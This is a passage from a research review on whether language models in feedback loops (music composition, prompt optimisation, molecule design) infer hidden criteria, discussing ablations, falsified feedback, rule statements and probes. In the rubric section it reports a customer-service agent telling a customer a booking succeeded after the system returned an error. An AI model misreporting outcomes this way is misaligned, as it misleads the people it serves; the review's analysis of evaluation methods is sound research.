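| LLM, direct proposals | 0.460 | 0.519 | 0.388 | 0.465 |
| LLM with code | 0.661 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| GP-BO | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.527 |
| TuRBO | 0.592 | 0.387 | 0.660 | 0.438 |
| CMA-ES | 0.484 | 0.361 | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| Random search | 0.216 | 0.273 | 0.219 | 0.106 |

Even without code, the LLM scored far above random search on all four types of task that had a random-search baseline. With code, it also beat every classical method on three of the four. On a fifth type, molecule design, which had no such baseline, the LLM did much better than two specialised methods. These results are evidence against the view that LLMs are poor optimisers in general.

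They are weaker evidence of learning from feedback. Random search spreads its guesses over the whole permitted range, whereas an LLM can start with sensible ones. The score rewards a quick start, since 70% of it is the quality of the best result so far, averaged over the run, and 30% depends on the final result. When Chen and colleagues hid the meaning of six practical tasks, the mean score of the LLM with code fell from 0.595 to 0.465. Some of the drop may have come from rescaling, because the hidden version also converted every setting to between 0 and 1. In another test, the score was 0.570 when TuRBO took over after the LLM had made a start, 0.569 when the LLM continued to the end, and 0.475 when TuRBO worked alone. This suggests that much of the LLM's contribution came early.

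The anonymous functions are the closest match to a hidden rater, because the model can't use any subject knowledge. Chen and colleagues gave one of these functions to seven recent models, all with access to code. Only GPT-6 Astra, at 0.664, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.608, scored above the GP-BO reference of 0.572. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.159. Each model had a single run, so the order could easily change, but the scores vary too widely to support a general claim that LLMs can or can't optimise.

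The closest evidence on gpt-oss-120b, the model used in the music experiment, comes from *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the model and CMA-ES 50 trials each on functions that the model knew only through its own guesses and their results. The model beat CMA-ES on 78 of 100 two-dimensional functions with many low points, where lower values were better. It won on only 37 of 100 physics problems whose good solutions were isolated, and on 11 of 48 problems in a standard five-dimensional set. On the five-dimensional set, it explored about 12% of the space, against 41% for CMA-ES. In a separate test, the researchers showed several models ten random points and found that the next proposal was always closer to the best point than to any of the others. This fits the explanation that the music loop lost to diverse generation because it stayed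 too close to its current best piece.

Results on tuning machine-learning systems are mixed as well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) found that classical methods beat purely LLM-based ones when all of them chose from the same fixed settings, and that several LLM methods did worse than random search. Two versions of an LLM method had feedback from every earlier trial, including those that had crashed because the computer ran out of memory, but they still crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, compared with 56% for random search. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), a comparison with equal budgets, attributes the LLM's head start to a default configuration rather than to the model.

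Research on program writing is closer to the comparison between the loop and diverse generation, because its baseline also samples from an LLM. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that improves programs over many generations, with sampling programs independently and keeping the best. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A second baseline, which showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and the baselines always used the strongest of its three models, so the comparison doesn't establish that the simpler methods are better. But it does show that good results in such a system may owe little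 to its use of scores.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the other side. Its method asks an LLM for many edits to the best program so far, keeps the best result and repeats. With the same number of LLM answers, it did better than repeated sampling from the original program at packing circles into a square and on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. A third problem, about sets of numbers, showed no significant difference. The model could read the code that scored its programs, so it had no hidden criterion to infer. The method also kept no record of earlier attempts apart from the best program and its score, so the model had no history from which to work out which changes had helped. The method's advantage must therefore have come from building on a good program.

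## Removing or falsifying parts of the loop

Comparing a loop with diverse generation shows only whether the whole procedure is worth running. Ablations can show which parts of it improve the results. In Hidaka and colleagues' music loop, the obvious components to remove or falsify are the description, the history, the rankings and the hypotheses.

| Change | Supports a learned criterion | Counts against one |
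|---|---|---|
| Remove the description | Gains shrink, especially once old rounds have left the history | Gains stay the same even when the prompt contains no history |
| Remove the history, keep the description | Gains stay the same | Gains fall to those of a loop that shows only the best piece so far |
| Show shuffled rankings | Gains shrink | Gains stay the same |
| Remove the hypotheses | Gains shrink | Gains stay the same |

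The results in the middle column are fairly weak evidence. Shuffling the rankings would hurt a model that has noticed only that pieces opening with C D E F do well, even though it hasn't learned that the rater likes rising lines. If shuffling makes no difference, nothing the model took from the rankings helped it compose, but it may have had the information and failed to act on it. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), one model answers questions and a second, which can see the correct answers, tells it how to improve. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), which reviews that work, reports that models can persist with a wrong answer despite such help.

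Removing the hypotheses is the least informative change. Each of the three pieces in a round comes from a different hypothesis, so without the hypotheses the pieces may be more alike, which by itself would lower the expected best score. Substituting hypotheses from a run with a different rater would keep the variety. If the gains stay the same, the model didn't need to write down its guesses, but it could still have learned from the rankings.

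### Falsifying feedback without changing anything else

Shuffling the rankings is difficult because they also determine the next reference piece. To remove only the information in the rankings, the program would use the true ranking to choose the reference and show the model a shuffled version. But the model would still see the true winner, because each round's winner becomes the next round's reference and the prompt identifies it as the top piece. The experimenter could shuffle only the three losing pieces, which tests much less, or replace the whole history with one from another rater. That history would be internally consistent but wrong for the current rater.

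Deleting feedback altogether also changes the length of the prompt and what the model sees of its own work. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) addressed this problem in program repair by using a placebo, as medical trials do. Small coding models attempted 378 programming tasks, with up to eight retries whenever a program failed. On each retry, the model saw either the original task alone, the task and the failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, or the task and the failed program with the actual test results. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the tasks when it saw only the original task and 68.8% in each of the other two conditions.

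The test results gave no measurable improvement over the bare notice at any model size up to seven billion parameters. Showing the failed program made the smaller models perform worse, probably because they tended to write almost the same program again. If Verma had compared retries with test results only against no retries, the test results would have seemed to add 12.2 points for the smallest Qwen model.

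Feedback can matter even for models this small. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) had models translate plain-language requirements into a formal notation for conditions over time. Accuracy fell by between 9.6 and 26.5 percentage points across four models when a generic instruction to try again replaced corrections that identified the faulty part. The largest drops were in models with three and seven billion parameters. A failed test provides less information than these corrections because it shows that something is wrong but not where, and a ranking without reasons provides even less.

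### The music loop without its description

To test the effect of the description, Hidaka and colleagues restored all 480 runs to their state after round 5, deleted the description from the prompts and reran rounds 6–10. For each run, they compared how much the reference piece's score grew with and without the description. They did not separately remove the history, the rankings or the hypotheses.

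The average growth was 0.13 points larger with the description. The differences had a standard deviation of 8.17 and a median of 0. If the 480 runs were independent, the standard error would be 8.17/√480, or about 0.37, and the 95% interval would be

0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.37, or about −0.6 to +0.9.

This is only approximate because each rater appears in 30 runs and each starting song in 16. Comparing two continuations of the same run cancels out a rater's or song's overall difficulty, but descriptions may still help more with some raters or songs than with others. If the true effect varied between raters with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error for raters in general would be about 0.45 and the interval about −0.7 to +1.0. The average also mixes functions on which a point means very different things.

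After correction for 16 tests, the description had a significant effect only in the C2–B2 range, where it added 0.74 points (interval 0.30 to 1.19). This effect is small, equivalent to lowering a melody by about a semitone, but fairly consistent. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points among those 30 runs, far below the 8.17 for all runs. If a rater's differences had a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval would extend about 3 points either side of the average, so an effect larger than 0.74 points could easily fail to reach significance.

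Some of the variation is chance. Hidaka and colleagues note that a run may not reproduce exactly even with the same random seed, because the model's output can depend on which other requests the server is processing. They could have measured this variation by repeating rounds 6–10 with the description still in place and checking how much the two continuations differed.

### Useless or redundant

The near-zero result may mean that the description contained nothing useful, or that it repeated information already in the history. The program deletes the oldest rounds only after round 10, so in rounds 6–10 the model could still see the five rounds on which it had based its description, and could draw the same conclusions again while writing its next hypotheses. The description also stays unchanged until the end of round 10, so the ablation tested only the first description in each run, which the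 model wrote after seeing just 15 new pieces.

The experimenter could separate the two readings by continuing each run from round 5 with both the history and the description, with only one of them, or with neither. The reference piece would stay in the prompt throughout. If the description is useless, the model should do no better with it alone than with neither. If the description is redundant, the model should do better with it alone than with neither, and perhaps as well as with the history alone. If the model does no better with the history alone than with neither, the gains in these rounds probably come from editing a good piece and keeping the best result.

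A simpler alternative is to remove the description for rounds 11–15, after the first five rounds have left the history. A drop in performance would show that the description had preserved something useful from those five rounds. No drop would be ambiguous, because the remaining rounds and the reference piece might be enough to maintain performance. *Bridging the Evidence-to-Execution Gap* (2026) takes the more direct approach with an agent that designs peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. One of its ablations clears the agent's written reflections from the prompt, and another deletes the details of past actions and results but keeps the reflections.

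Work on other loops suggests that a description or a long history may not help. *MoMHa* (2026) used an LLM to improve the program that surrounds another LLM. On a text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% when the optimising LLM received only scores, 34.9% when it also received a written summary, and 57.0% when it received full records. The summary probably didn't help because it hid which step had failed. In *AReaL-TIK* (2026), an agent tried to speed up programs for graphics processors. Withholding the records of earlier attempts mainly affected how much text the agent processed within the allowed number of steps. The agent still had its best program and the latest test report, so it could keep improving the program without a longer history.

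### Prompt optimisers given the wrong answers

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, falsified the feedback in loops where an LLM improves a prompt. The LLM answers training questions using the current prompt and is shown how its answers compare with the correct ones. It then writes advice on changing the answers, turns this into advice on changing the prompt, and rewrites the prompt. Some researchers call such advice a textual gradient, by analogy with the gradients used in machine learning to adjust a model's weights and reduce its errors.

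If the analogy holds, wrong answers in the training data should make the prompt worse. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies) and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run updated the prompt ten times, using three training questions per update, and then measured accuracy on separate test questions. In some runs, the new prompt always replaced the old one. In others, the LLM wrote three new prompts and the program kept the best if it scored higher than the old one on a further set of questions.

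For the science questions, the program replaced each correct answer with the next option on the list. It used random answers for the logic puzzles and added a random whole number to each arithmetic answer. Accuracy did not drop significantly in any of the 12 comparisons. Leaving out the answers lowered accuracy only on Web of Lies, and only when the new prompt always replaced the old one.

Some of these null results are stronger evidence than others. When new prompts always replaced old ones, each condition had 30 runs, which gave a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). With selection, each condition had only five runs and the chance was 12%, so those comparisons provide almost no evidence that there was no effect. The 30-run comparisons could also have missed smaller effects.

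The optimiser did gain something from the training questions. Asking the LLM to improve the prompt without showing it any questions raised accuracy on science and arithmetic, but the full loop did better on arithmetic and, without selection, on Web of Lies. Melcer and colleagues' explanation is that the loop mostly produces general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to finish, and rarely uses anything specific to one question. An LLM can find such advice by looking at its own attempts, even if the answer key is wrong.

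When the loop ran for 100 updates with correct answers, accuracy on the training questions was about the same as after ten. With wrong answers, the loop didn't learn to reproduce them even after 100 updates. The science questions are the most interesting case because "choose the option after the right one" is a short rule that would fit in a prompt. A loop that inferred the criterion from its feedback could have found it. The LLM may have avoided the rule, though, because it was instructed to make the prompt better at the task and could probably detect that many of the answers marked correct were wrong.

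False feedback can even help, as it did with one successful Web of Lies prompt. Melcer and colleagues divided the prompt into eight sections, tested it without each section in turn, and then tested each section alone. The section that mattered contained an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely and a false claim that every puzzle had a definite answer. It came from a variant of the loop in which an LLM critic judged the answers, and the critic's feedback had wrongly described one puzzle as completely solvable. The false rule raised the model's accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" too often. Testing sections this way would also work on the music descriptions. If deleting "two voices" from a description makes no difference to the score but deleting a sentence about rising lines lowers it, the model was using the sentence about rising lines.

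### Molecules with mismatched comments

The molecule-design experiment by Lee and colleagues gave a very different result. When they kept the loop but attached the written comments to the wrong pairs of molecules, the average score over the six protein targets fell from 9.91 to 7.81. Correctly matched comments beat mismatched comments, yes-or-no feedback and independent sampling without feedback on all six proteins, so their advantage doesn't depend on one target.

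Lee and colleagues also emphasise that mismatched comments did worse than no feedback, but this claim is less well supported. Mismatched comments scored higher on three of the six proteins, and nearly all of the difference in the averages comes from one protein, PPARG, which scored 6.78 with mismatched comments and 8.63 with no feedback. Two results for different proteins and conditions are also identical, at 8.793 ± 0.921, which may be a copying error.

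The researchers then mismatched only some of the comments. For a protein called ADRB1, the score was 10.62 with true comments, 9.28 with a quarter of them mismatched, 10.21 with half and 6.60 with all. The score for PPARG was also better with half mismatched than with a quarter. Chance probably explains why half gave better scores than a quarter, but the drop from all true to all mismatched is large.

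In a more direct test, an LLM judge saw a new molecule with two sets of comments, one true and one scrambled, and decided which set the molecule followed more closely. The judge chose the true comments in 81% of 400 comparisons, so the model was using the comments it received.

This still isn't evidence that the model inferred a hidden criterion, because the prompt stated the goal, a formula combining strong binding with drug-likeness. The model needed the comments to find molecules that met a known goal. The yes-or-no feedback is closer to the music experiment's rankings, although the model knew the goal in this condition too. It led to better results than no feedback on three proteins and worse results on the other three.

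### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is probably what the model already knows. Claude can judge whether a prompt is clear or an argument incomplete, but an LLM can't reliably tell from a molecule's formula how strongly it will bind to a protein. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) provides some support for this. It flipped 20%, 40% and 60% of the external verdicts on a model's work, and found that comments on individual turns, which didn't depend on the verdicts, partly offset the effect. Without such a second source, losing the feedback should lower performance more. In *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026), an LLM wrote programs for problems that included solving a maze and packing circles. Removing diagnostic feedback lowered performance by 11% to 31%, to nearly the level of random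 selection.

The two experiments also measure different things. A comment on a molecule can help the LLM improve that molecule, and the final score counts the best molecule for the same protein. A comment on a logic puzzle raises the test score only if it contains a lesson that applies to other puzzles. Feedback can therefore greatly help the LLM improve one item while teaching it almost nothing about the general rule. The molecule loop also ran for 1,000 steps, compared with ten updates in the main prompt experiments, so small advantages had much more time to build up.

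The type of falsification matters too. Melcer and colleagues changed the correct answer but left the question and the model's own attempt intact, whereas Lee and colleagues mismatched whole comments. Bad advice can mislead a model, so the drop in performance may exaggerate how much the true comments helped. A neutral notice like Verma's would have separated the loss of good advice from the harm of bad advice.

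Prompt optimisation can also be sensitive to feedback. *STEVE* (2026) found that one round of feedback on wrongly answered questions improved a prompt, while feedback only on correctly answered questions made it worse than the original. This may help explain why false answers did so little harm in Melcer and colleagues' experiments. A false answer key makes many correct answers look wrong, and advice to check the work more carefully can be useful even when the work was right.

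General knowledge is a poor substitute for feedback with the music raters, as it is with the proteins. But the music rankings resemble the yes-or-no verdicts, which helped very little, so shuffling them may or may not worsen the results. The best raters to test this on are the C2–B2 range and the combination of a rising contour with 150 BPM, because they are the only two for which the loop clearly beat diverse generation.

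## Checking the rule the model states

Every five rounds, the model in the music loop writes a description of what the rater seems to value. These descriptions are easy to overrate, because a fluent paragraph about texture and balance can sound well informed without helping anyone decide which of two songs the rater would prefer. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. A tougher check is to give a reader only the description and see whether they can follow it as a set of instructions.

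1. Collect the description. At the end of the run, make a copy of it and ask the model, in the copy, to state the rule so that a stranger could rank any two pieces. The descriptions from the loop itself are meant to guide the next composition, so they may be full of advice on composing and leave out the criterion.
2. Compare the description with the true criterion, part by part. If the rater likes rising lines at 150 BPM, the parts are the top line, its direction, the tempo and the target of 150. Mark each part as present, missing or wrong, and list everything in the description that the rater ignores. Whoever does the marking shouldn't know how high the run scored.
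3. Give the description to a fresh model, which has seen none of the run's pieces, hypotheses or rankings, and ask it which of two held-back songs the rater would prefer.
4. Compute the share of pairs it orders correctly. Compare this with the shares for a model told nothing and for a model told the true criterion.

The part-by-part comparison follows *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026), which tested four models on 48 invented rules. Each item had several attributes at a low, medium or high level, and a rule might require, for example, that at least two of three particular attributes have an allowed level. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples. The researchers checked that only one rule fit the examples, so ambiguous evidence could not explain a wrong answer. The models often labelled new items accurately but got the rule as a whole wrong. Their usual mistake was to include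 too much, either attributes that didn't matter or levels that the rule excluded. All four models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

Superfluous details can do harm. When Liu and colleagues told the models which attributes and levels mattered, the models stated the rule correctly much more often, but adding one plausible false level to that hint undid much of the gain. One wrong detail in a description could mislead a fresh reader in the same way.

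Liu and colleagues count a stated rule as correct, however it is worded, if it gives the same answer as the true rule for every possible input, or for a sample of up to 4,096 when there are too many to check. A tester can do something similar with music by turning the description into a program, as Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) did in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* when they had a model translate its rules into Python. The program could rank both the 1,800 pieces from diverse generation and the held-back songs. If it ranks them well and the fresh model doesn't, the description is good and the fresh model applied it badly. The tester has to check what the translation added, because a program needs a number for the tempo and "a livelier tempo" doesn't give one.

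The score depends heavily on which new items the tester chooses. Suppose a rater likes rising lines, and the new items are the invented melodies 2, 5 and 6 from the table near the beginning. A reader told "fewer voices are better" would order two of the three pairs correctly, and a reader told "start with C D E F" would get all three wrong, though neither description is right. A score well above chance may only mean that the stated feature happens to correlate with the true one in the new songs, and a score well below chance may mean that the correlation is negative. The tester therefore again needs pairs that the description and the true criterion order differently.

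### Four descriptions from the music loop

Hidaka and colleagues traced four runs in detail. They chose these four as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often each kind of description occurs.

| Rater | Score at the start and after selected rounds | What the model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 150 BPM | 13.9; 47.2 (round 1); 55.8 (round 10); 67.0 (round 17) | Raise the tempo through local changes |
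| Rising contour, song 7 | 50.3; 92.6 (round 1); 97.3 (round 20) | Keep the sequence C D E F G A B c |
| Rising contour, song 10 | 48.4; 67.4 (round 1); 89.4 (round 6); 93.3 (round 9); 100 (round 12) | A major, two voices, one note per bar, root-position triads, even rhythm |
| Sad | 28.1; 56.6 (round 1); 81.8 (round 2); 82.8 (round 8); 88.9 (round 16) | Functional harmony in B-flat major, steady 4/4, call-and-response motifs, a short bridge |

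In the only run with a perfect score, the model never wrote in its description that the line should rise, which was the criterion. When it cut the piece from five voices to two, it also introduced a scale-like tune in A major. In round 6, while changing the rhythm, it happened to write a melody that only went up. Every later reference piece kept that melody, so the model could keep producing rising lines by editing the reference. This is one way a loop can raise scores without relying on its description, and it fits the finding that deleting the descriptions hardly changed how fast scores grew. A fresh model given this description would favour songs in A major with few voices, and would probably do little better than guess because key has nothing to do with contour.

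The description from song 7 is harder to mark. C D E F G A B c is a rising scale, so a generous reader might conclude that the rater likes tunes that climb, and would then order new songs quite well. A literal reader would look for that exact sequence, probably find it in none of the held-back songs, and have no basis for ordering them. The test is worth running both ways, once with an instruction to apply only what is written and once with permission to generalise. If the reader succeeds only when allowed to generalise, the reader supplied part of the general rule.

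By the end of that run, the model was adjusting dynamics and accents, which the contour program ignores. The score of 97.3 matches 36 upward moves out of 37, so it could barely rise any further. Changes that didn't affect the melodic line produced ties. In a tie, the new piece still replaces the reference, so a model that overlooked the tie marks could easily have mistaken a change that didn't raise the score for an improvement.

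The sad rater's criterion is whatever the classifier Music2Emo computes from the sound, so the tester can't compare the description with it part by part and can only use the fresh-reader test. The tester should keep the word "sad" out of the instructions, because a reader who knew it would rely on minor keys and slow tempi and might do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the description.

### What counts as the true rule

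In the tempo run, the target was 150 BPM for the whole piece. The model inferred that faster was better but treated the tempo of particular passages as what mattered. This was partly right, because this rater averages all the tempo markings, so short fast passages did raise the score.

Inverting the formula partly recovers the tempo markings from the scores. A score of 47.2 corresponds to an average marking of 120 BPM, and 55.8 to 126.7. In round 10 the model sped up a section in 6/8 time to 140 BPM, and three markings of 120, 120 and 140 average 126.7. In round 17 it set a single bar to 150. Such changes raise this rater's score a lot. A song at 120 BPM scores 47.2, and marking one bar at 150 would raise that to 68.7. Marking that bar at 180 instead would raise it to the full 100, even though no bar would be at 150.

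"Local changes of tempo help" was a poor criterion because it didn't specify a target tempo. A reader with only this description couldn't tell whether the rater would prefer 150 BPM or 200.

The true rule in this test should be what the program computes, not what its name suggests, because the program produced every ranking the model was given. The experimenter may also want to compare the model's answer with the intended rule, for instance if the results are meant to support conclusions about listeners, but should do so separately. The two rules agree on all songs with a single tempo marking, so the tester needs new songs with several markings to tell them apart.

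Something similar may have happened with song 10. If a melody note stops while a chord underneath it continues, the highest sounding note then belongs to the chord, and the contour program counts a downward move. Such drops are less likely when the music has few voices and an even rhythm, with notes and chords that end together. The score of 93.3 matches 14 upward moves out of 15, and it rose to 100 when the model put a rest after every note and chord. The rests may have removed the last downward move, but this is a guess that anyone with both versions of the music could check by listing the moves.

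A marker who crossed out "two voices" and "even rhythm" as irrelevant might therefore be wrong. It is safer to change one listed feature at a time in several pieces and have the program score them again. This takes very little effort with a simulated rater, and it shows which features affect the score and which only appeared alongside those that do.

### Proposing a rule and applying it

The fresh-reader test assumes that the reader can apply a good rule. In 2023 this was often false. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few examples of a hidden rule and asked it to propose rules. A program tested each proposal on the examples, and GPT-4 was given the failures of the best one and tried again, for up to three rounds of five proposals. One of the four sets of tasks, MiniSCAN, used an invented language whose words stood for sequences of colours. A program applying GPT-4's rules to new examples solved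 85% of the tasks completely. When GPT-4 answered without stating a rule, it got 61.7% of the individual examples right but solved no task completely.

The researchers then had GPT-4 apply its own rules to the new examples. On MiniSCAN, the share of tasks solved completely fell from more than 80% to almost zero. It fell on the other sets too, though usually by less. A tester who relied on GPT-4 as the fresh reader would have rejected many correct rules.

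GPT-4 also tended to repair a failing rule by adding an exception instead of starting again. In a task on lists of numbers, "remove the value 2" became "remove the value 6 if present, otherwise remove the value 2". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes the same habit in o3, a later OpenAI model, which sometimes wrote a separate case for each example in a visual puzzle. In one puzzle, o3's rule was to delete the most common colour, which picked out the grey template shape only because grey happened to be the most common colour in every example. Such a rule can still give the right answer on a new item by luck, which is another reason to choose the new items carefully.

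For newer models, the difficulty now seems to be finding the rule. *OdysseyArena* (2026) put models in interactive environments with hidden rules. Frontier models succeeded almost every time when told the rules, but did much worse when they had to discover them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in most of the environments, was released in late 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

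A model can still misapply a rule that has many steps. In an example from *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a fox starts with seven "ashen frosts", and a chain of rules makes it lose three "forbidden voids" and two frosts for each void lost. The correct answer is one. The model was given every rule but stopped after the first and answered seven. Most of the music criteria are much simpler, but reading the top line out of several voices in ABC notation also takes many steps. When gpt-oss-120b received only a description from the loop, it ordered held-back songs little better than chance. Hidaka and colleagues never gave it the true criterion for comparison, so the cause may have been bad descriptions or the model's poor reading of scores.

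*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent comparison between acting on a rule and stating it, and includes gpt-oss-120b among its models. In a text game, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. The model reads accounts of earlier adventurers, from which it can work out the rule, then has to buy the right weapon and carry out the remaining steps. In a separate task, it has to state the rule. On average, people beat the strongest model by 13% on completing the game task efficiently and by 30% on stating the rule. Only seven people took part, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the larger gap on stating the rule is some evidence that a model's description of a rule can understate what the model is able to do.

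*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports a closer connection. On tasks that combine pictures with text, the models that stated more accurate rules also gave more correct answers. But this compares different models, and a better model may be better at both. The result doesn't show that a model answers correctly because it stated the rule correctly, or that a model that can't state a rule has failed to learn it.

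In the *FALSIFYBENCH* games that models lost, they were more likely to propose rules about surface features of the words than about their meaning. The number of voices in a score is a similarly obvious surface feature, whereas the direction of the top line is harder to identify.

### Rubrics extracted from outcomes and preferences

Researchers have also extracted written criteria for practical use and tested them on new cases. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, a method for writing a rubric (a list of marking criteria) that a judge can use to decide whether a customer-service agent did what the customer asked. A model marks transcripts with a general rubric, receives the correct verdicts for the ones it marked wrongly, and rewrites the rubric. The researchers then stopped revising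 the rubric and had a judge apply it to 62 transcripts of tasks not used in the rewriting. The judge was given only the rubric and one transcript at a time, much like the fresh reader above.

The new rubric produced correct verdicts on 77.4% of the transcripts, compared with 72.6% for the general one. The difference amounts to three transcripts and is not statistically significant. Quinn and colleagues put more weight on false passes, which are failures that the judge marks as successes. These fell by a third, from 9 to 6 out of 52, although Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many.

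The result looks even weaker against a simple baseline. A judge that failed every transcript would have been right 83.9% of the time, because 52 of the 62 were failures. A rubric that captured the criterion should comfortably beat that, but with either rubric the judge recognised only two of the ten successes. The judge was a model with seven billion parameters, and it might have misapplied a good rubric. Giving the same text to a stronger model would help show whether the judge or the rubric was at fault.

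The three changed verdicts are more encouraging than the percentages. In one transcript, the booking system returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The transcript passed under the general rubric. The new rubric included criteria on checking orders and fulfilling requests, and the judge failed the transcript, citing criteria from that rubric. With a written rule, a person can check the reason for a verdict as well as the verdict itself.

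*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI on a reward model whose criterion nobody knew. Reward models are trained on people's choices between answers, and companies use them to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers trained one model to write rubrics. A second model used each rubric to choose between pairs of answers, and the researchers scored the rubric by how well these choices matched the reward model's. For a reward model based on ordinary users, the rubrics agreed with held-out preferences about 76% of the time. Rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices reached only about 64%, probably because people's choices are noisier.

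A rubric should be measured by its improvement over a capable judge with no rubric, rather than over the 50% expected from guessing, because such a judge already applies criteria of its own. The same judge helped to select the rubrics and then tested them, so they may work better with that model than with others. A judge from a different model family would provide a stricter test. The rubric also fails to account for about a quarter of the pairs, and another rubric with different criteria might fit just as well.

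Even so, the rubrics provided leads to investigate. One for the ordinary users' reward model gave high weight to concrete results, even ones with minor inaccuracies. Another, for a reward model that compares web pages, gave most weight to content and appearance, and that reward model did prefer a better-looking page with broken buttons. For a second group of users, experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, early rubrics contained many overrides and caps on the score, while later ones were simpler and predicted held-out preferences better. Adding exceptions is therefore probably a bad sign in the music descriptions too.

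### Knowledge that a model does not put into words

All of this tests what a model can state, but people know things they cannot state. The psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent reported an example in 1984. Their participants set the size of the workforce in a simulated sugar factory to reach a target output. Practice made them better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Explaining the system to them improved their answers but not their control.

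Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that stated reasons can also be wrong. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when asked for a reason. This work is a reason not to trust a good description, and equally a reason not to dismiss a model that gives a bad one. A model could write "the rater likes rising lines" because people often say that about melodies, while actually composing by copying its last successful melody.

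*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises the related possibility that a language model could sort examples correctly using a complicated function that only approximates the rule and can't be put naturally into words. If such a model were asked for its rule, its answer would be a guess about its own behaviour.

The comparison with people has limits. Practice in the sugar factory changed the participants, so they could return the next day and still do well. In the music loop the model's weights stay fixed, so any unspoken knowledge has to come from the history each time the model reads it. In the run that scored 100, the model could have simply copied the rising melody from its prompt, without any unspoken knowledge.

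Critics of the factory experiments, notably David Shanks and Mark St. John in 1994, replied that participants may have had conscious knowledge that the questions didn't cover. An open request for a description could miss a model's knowledge in the same way. A more sensitive question would list all sixteen raters and ask the model to choose one. If it chose "rising contour" but had never mentioned direction, it had the information and had not stated it. The tester should also ask a model without the history, in case it would choose "rising contour" anyway.

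Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They train a probe, a simple formula that estimates a known quantity from those numbers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this while three models played games with hidden information, such as an opponent's strategy or private card. One of the models was gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model in the music experiment. For four of the five quantities tested, the probe's estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

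The models made little use of this information when choosing moves. In repeated two-player games, the best reply to the strategy the probe estimated would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The models also failed to play the best reply to their stated beliefs.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found much the same when models had to find their way across a small grid or shop on a simulated website. In 37.5% of grid positions, the probe identified the best move but gpt-oss-20b chose a worse one. The reverse happened in 0.1%. In the shopping task, changing Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's hidden states in a direction associated with better actions raised its score from 0.358 to 0.452. This kind of information could therefore improve a model's choices, although the model often didn't use it.

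These results make it plausible, but don't show, that gpt-oss-120b extracted more from the rankings than it wrote in its descriptions. A probe learns from correct answers that the model never sees, so it may do some of the inference itself. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training an equally simple formula on the raw facts of the game. The formula was nearly as accurate as the probe for the opponent's strategy but stayed near chance for two quantities that required more inference, so in those cases the model must have done some of the inference. In their paper, "belief" means only the most accurate estimate that such a probe can recover, which is weaker than the usual meaning.

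A probe for rising lines would prove very little in the music experiment, because any model that can read ABC notation probably detects when a tune rises. The probe would have to identify what the rater likes. Since the model's weights are public, someone could replay the 480 histories and train a probe to identify which of the sixteen raters produced the rankings. They could train it on runs from twenty of the starting songs and test it on runs from the other ten. The probe would need to beat a formula trained only on features of the latest reference piece, because in a successful run with the rising-contour rater, the rater can already be identified from that piece.

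## Asking the model to predict preferences on unseen items

A tester can also show the model two new pieces and ask which one the rater would prefer, without using the description or the hidden states. This test follows directly from the definition of a criterion as something that orders any two items. The model doesn't have to put a rule into words or compose anything. Hidaka and colleagues used this test to find out whether the model could apply what it had gathered in the loop to songs from outside it.

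### How the prediction task works

The test covered five of the sixteen raters: the C2–B2 range, the falling contour, the 60-second duration, Music2Emo's "sad", and the combination of a rising contour with 150 BPM. The 30 held-back songs make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, and the model judged all of them. Using every pair rules out a lucky or convenient selection. But each song appears in 29 pairs, so misreading one song can produce many wrong answers.

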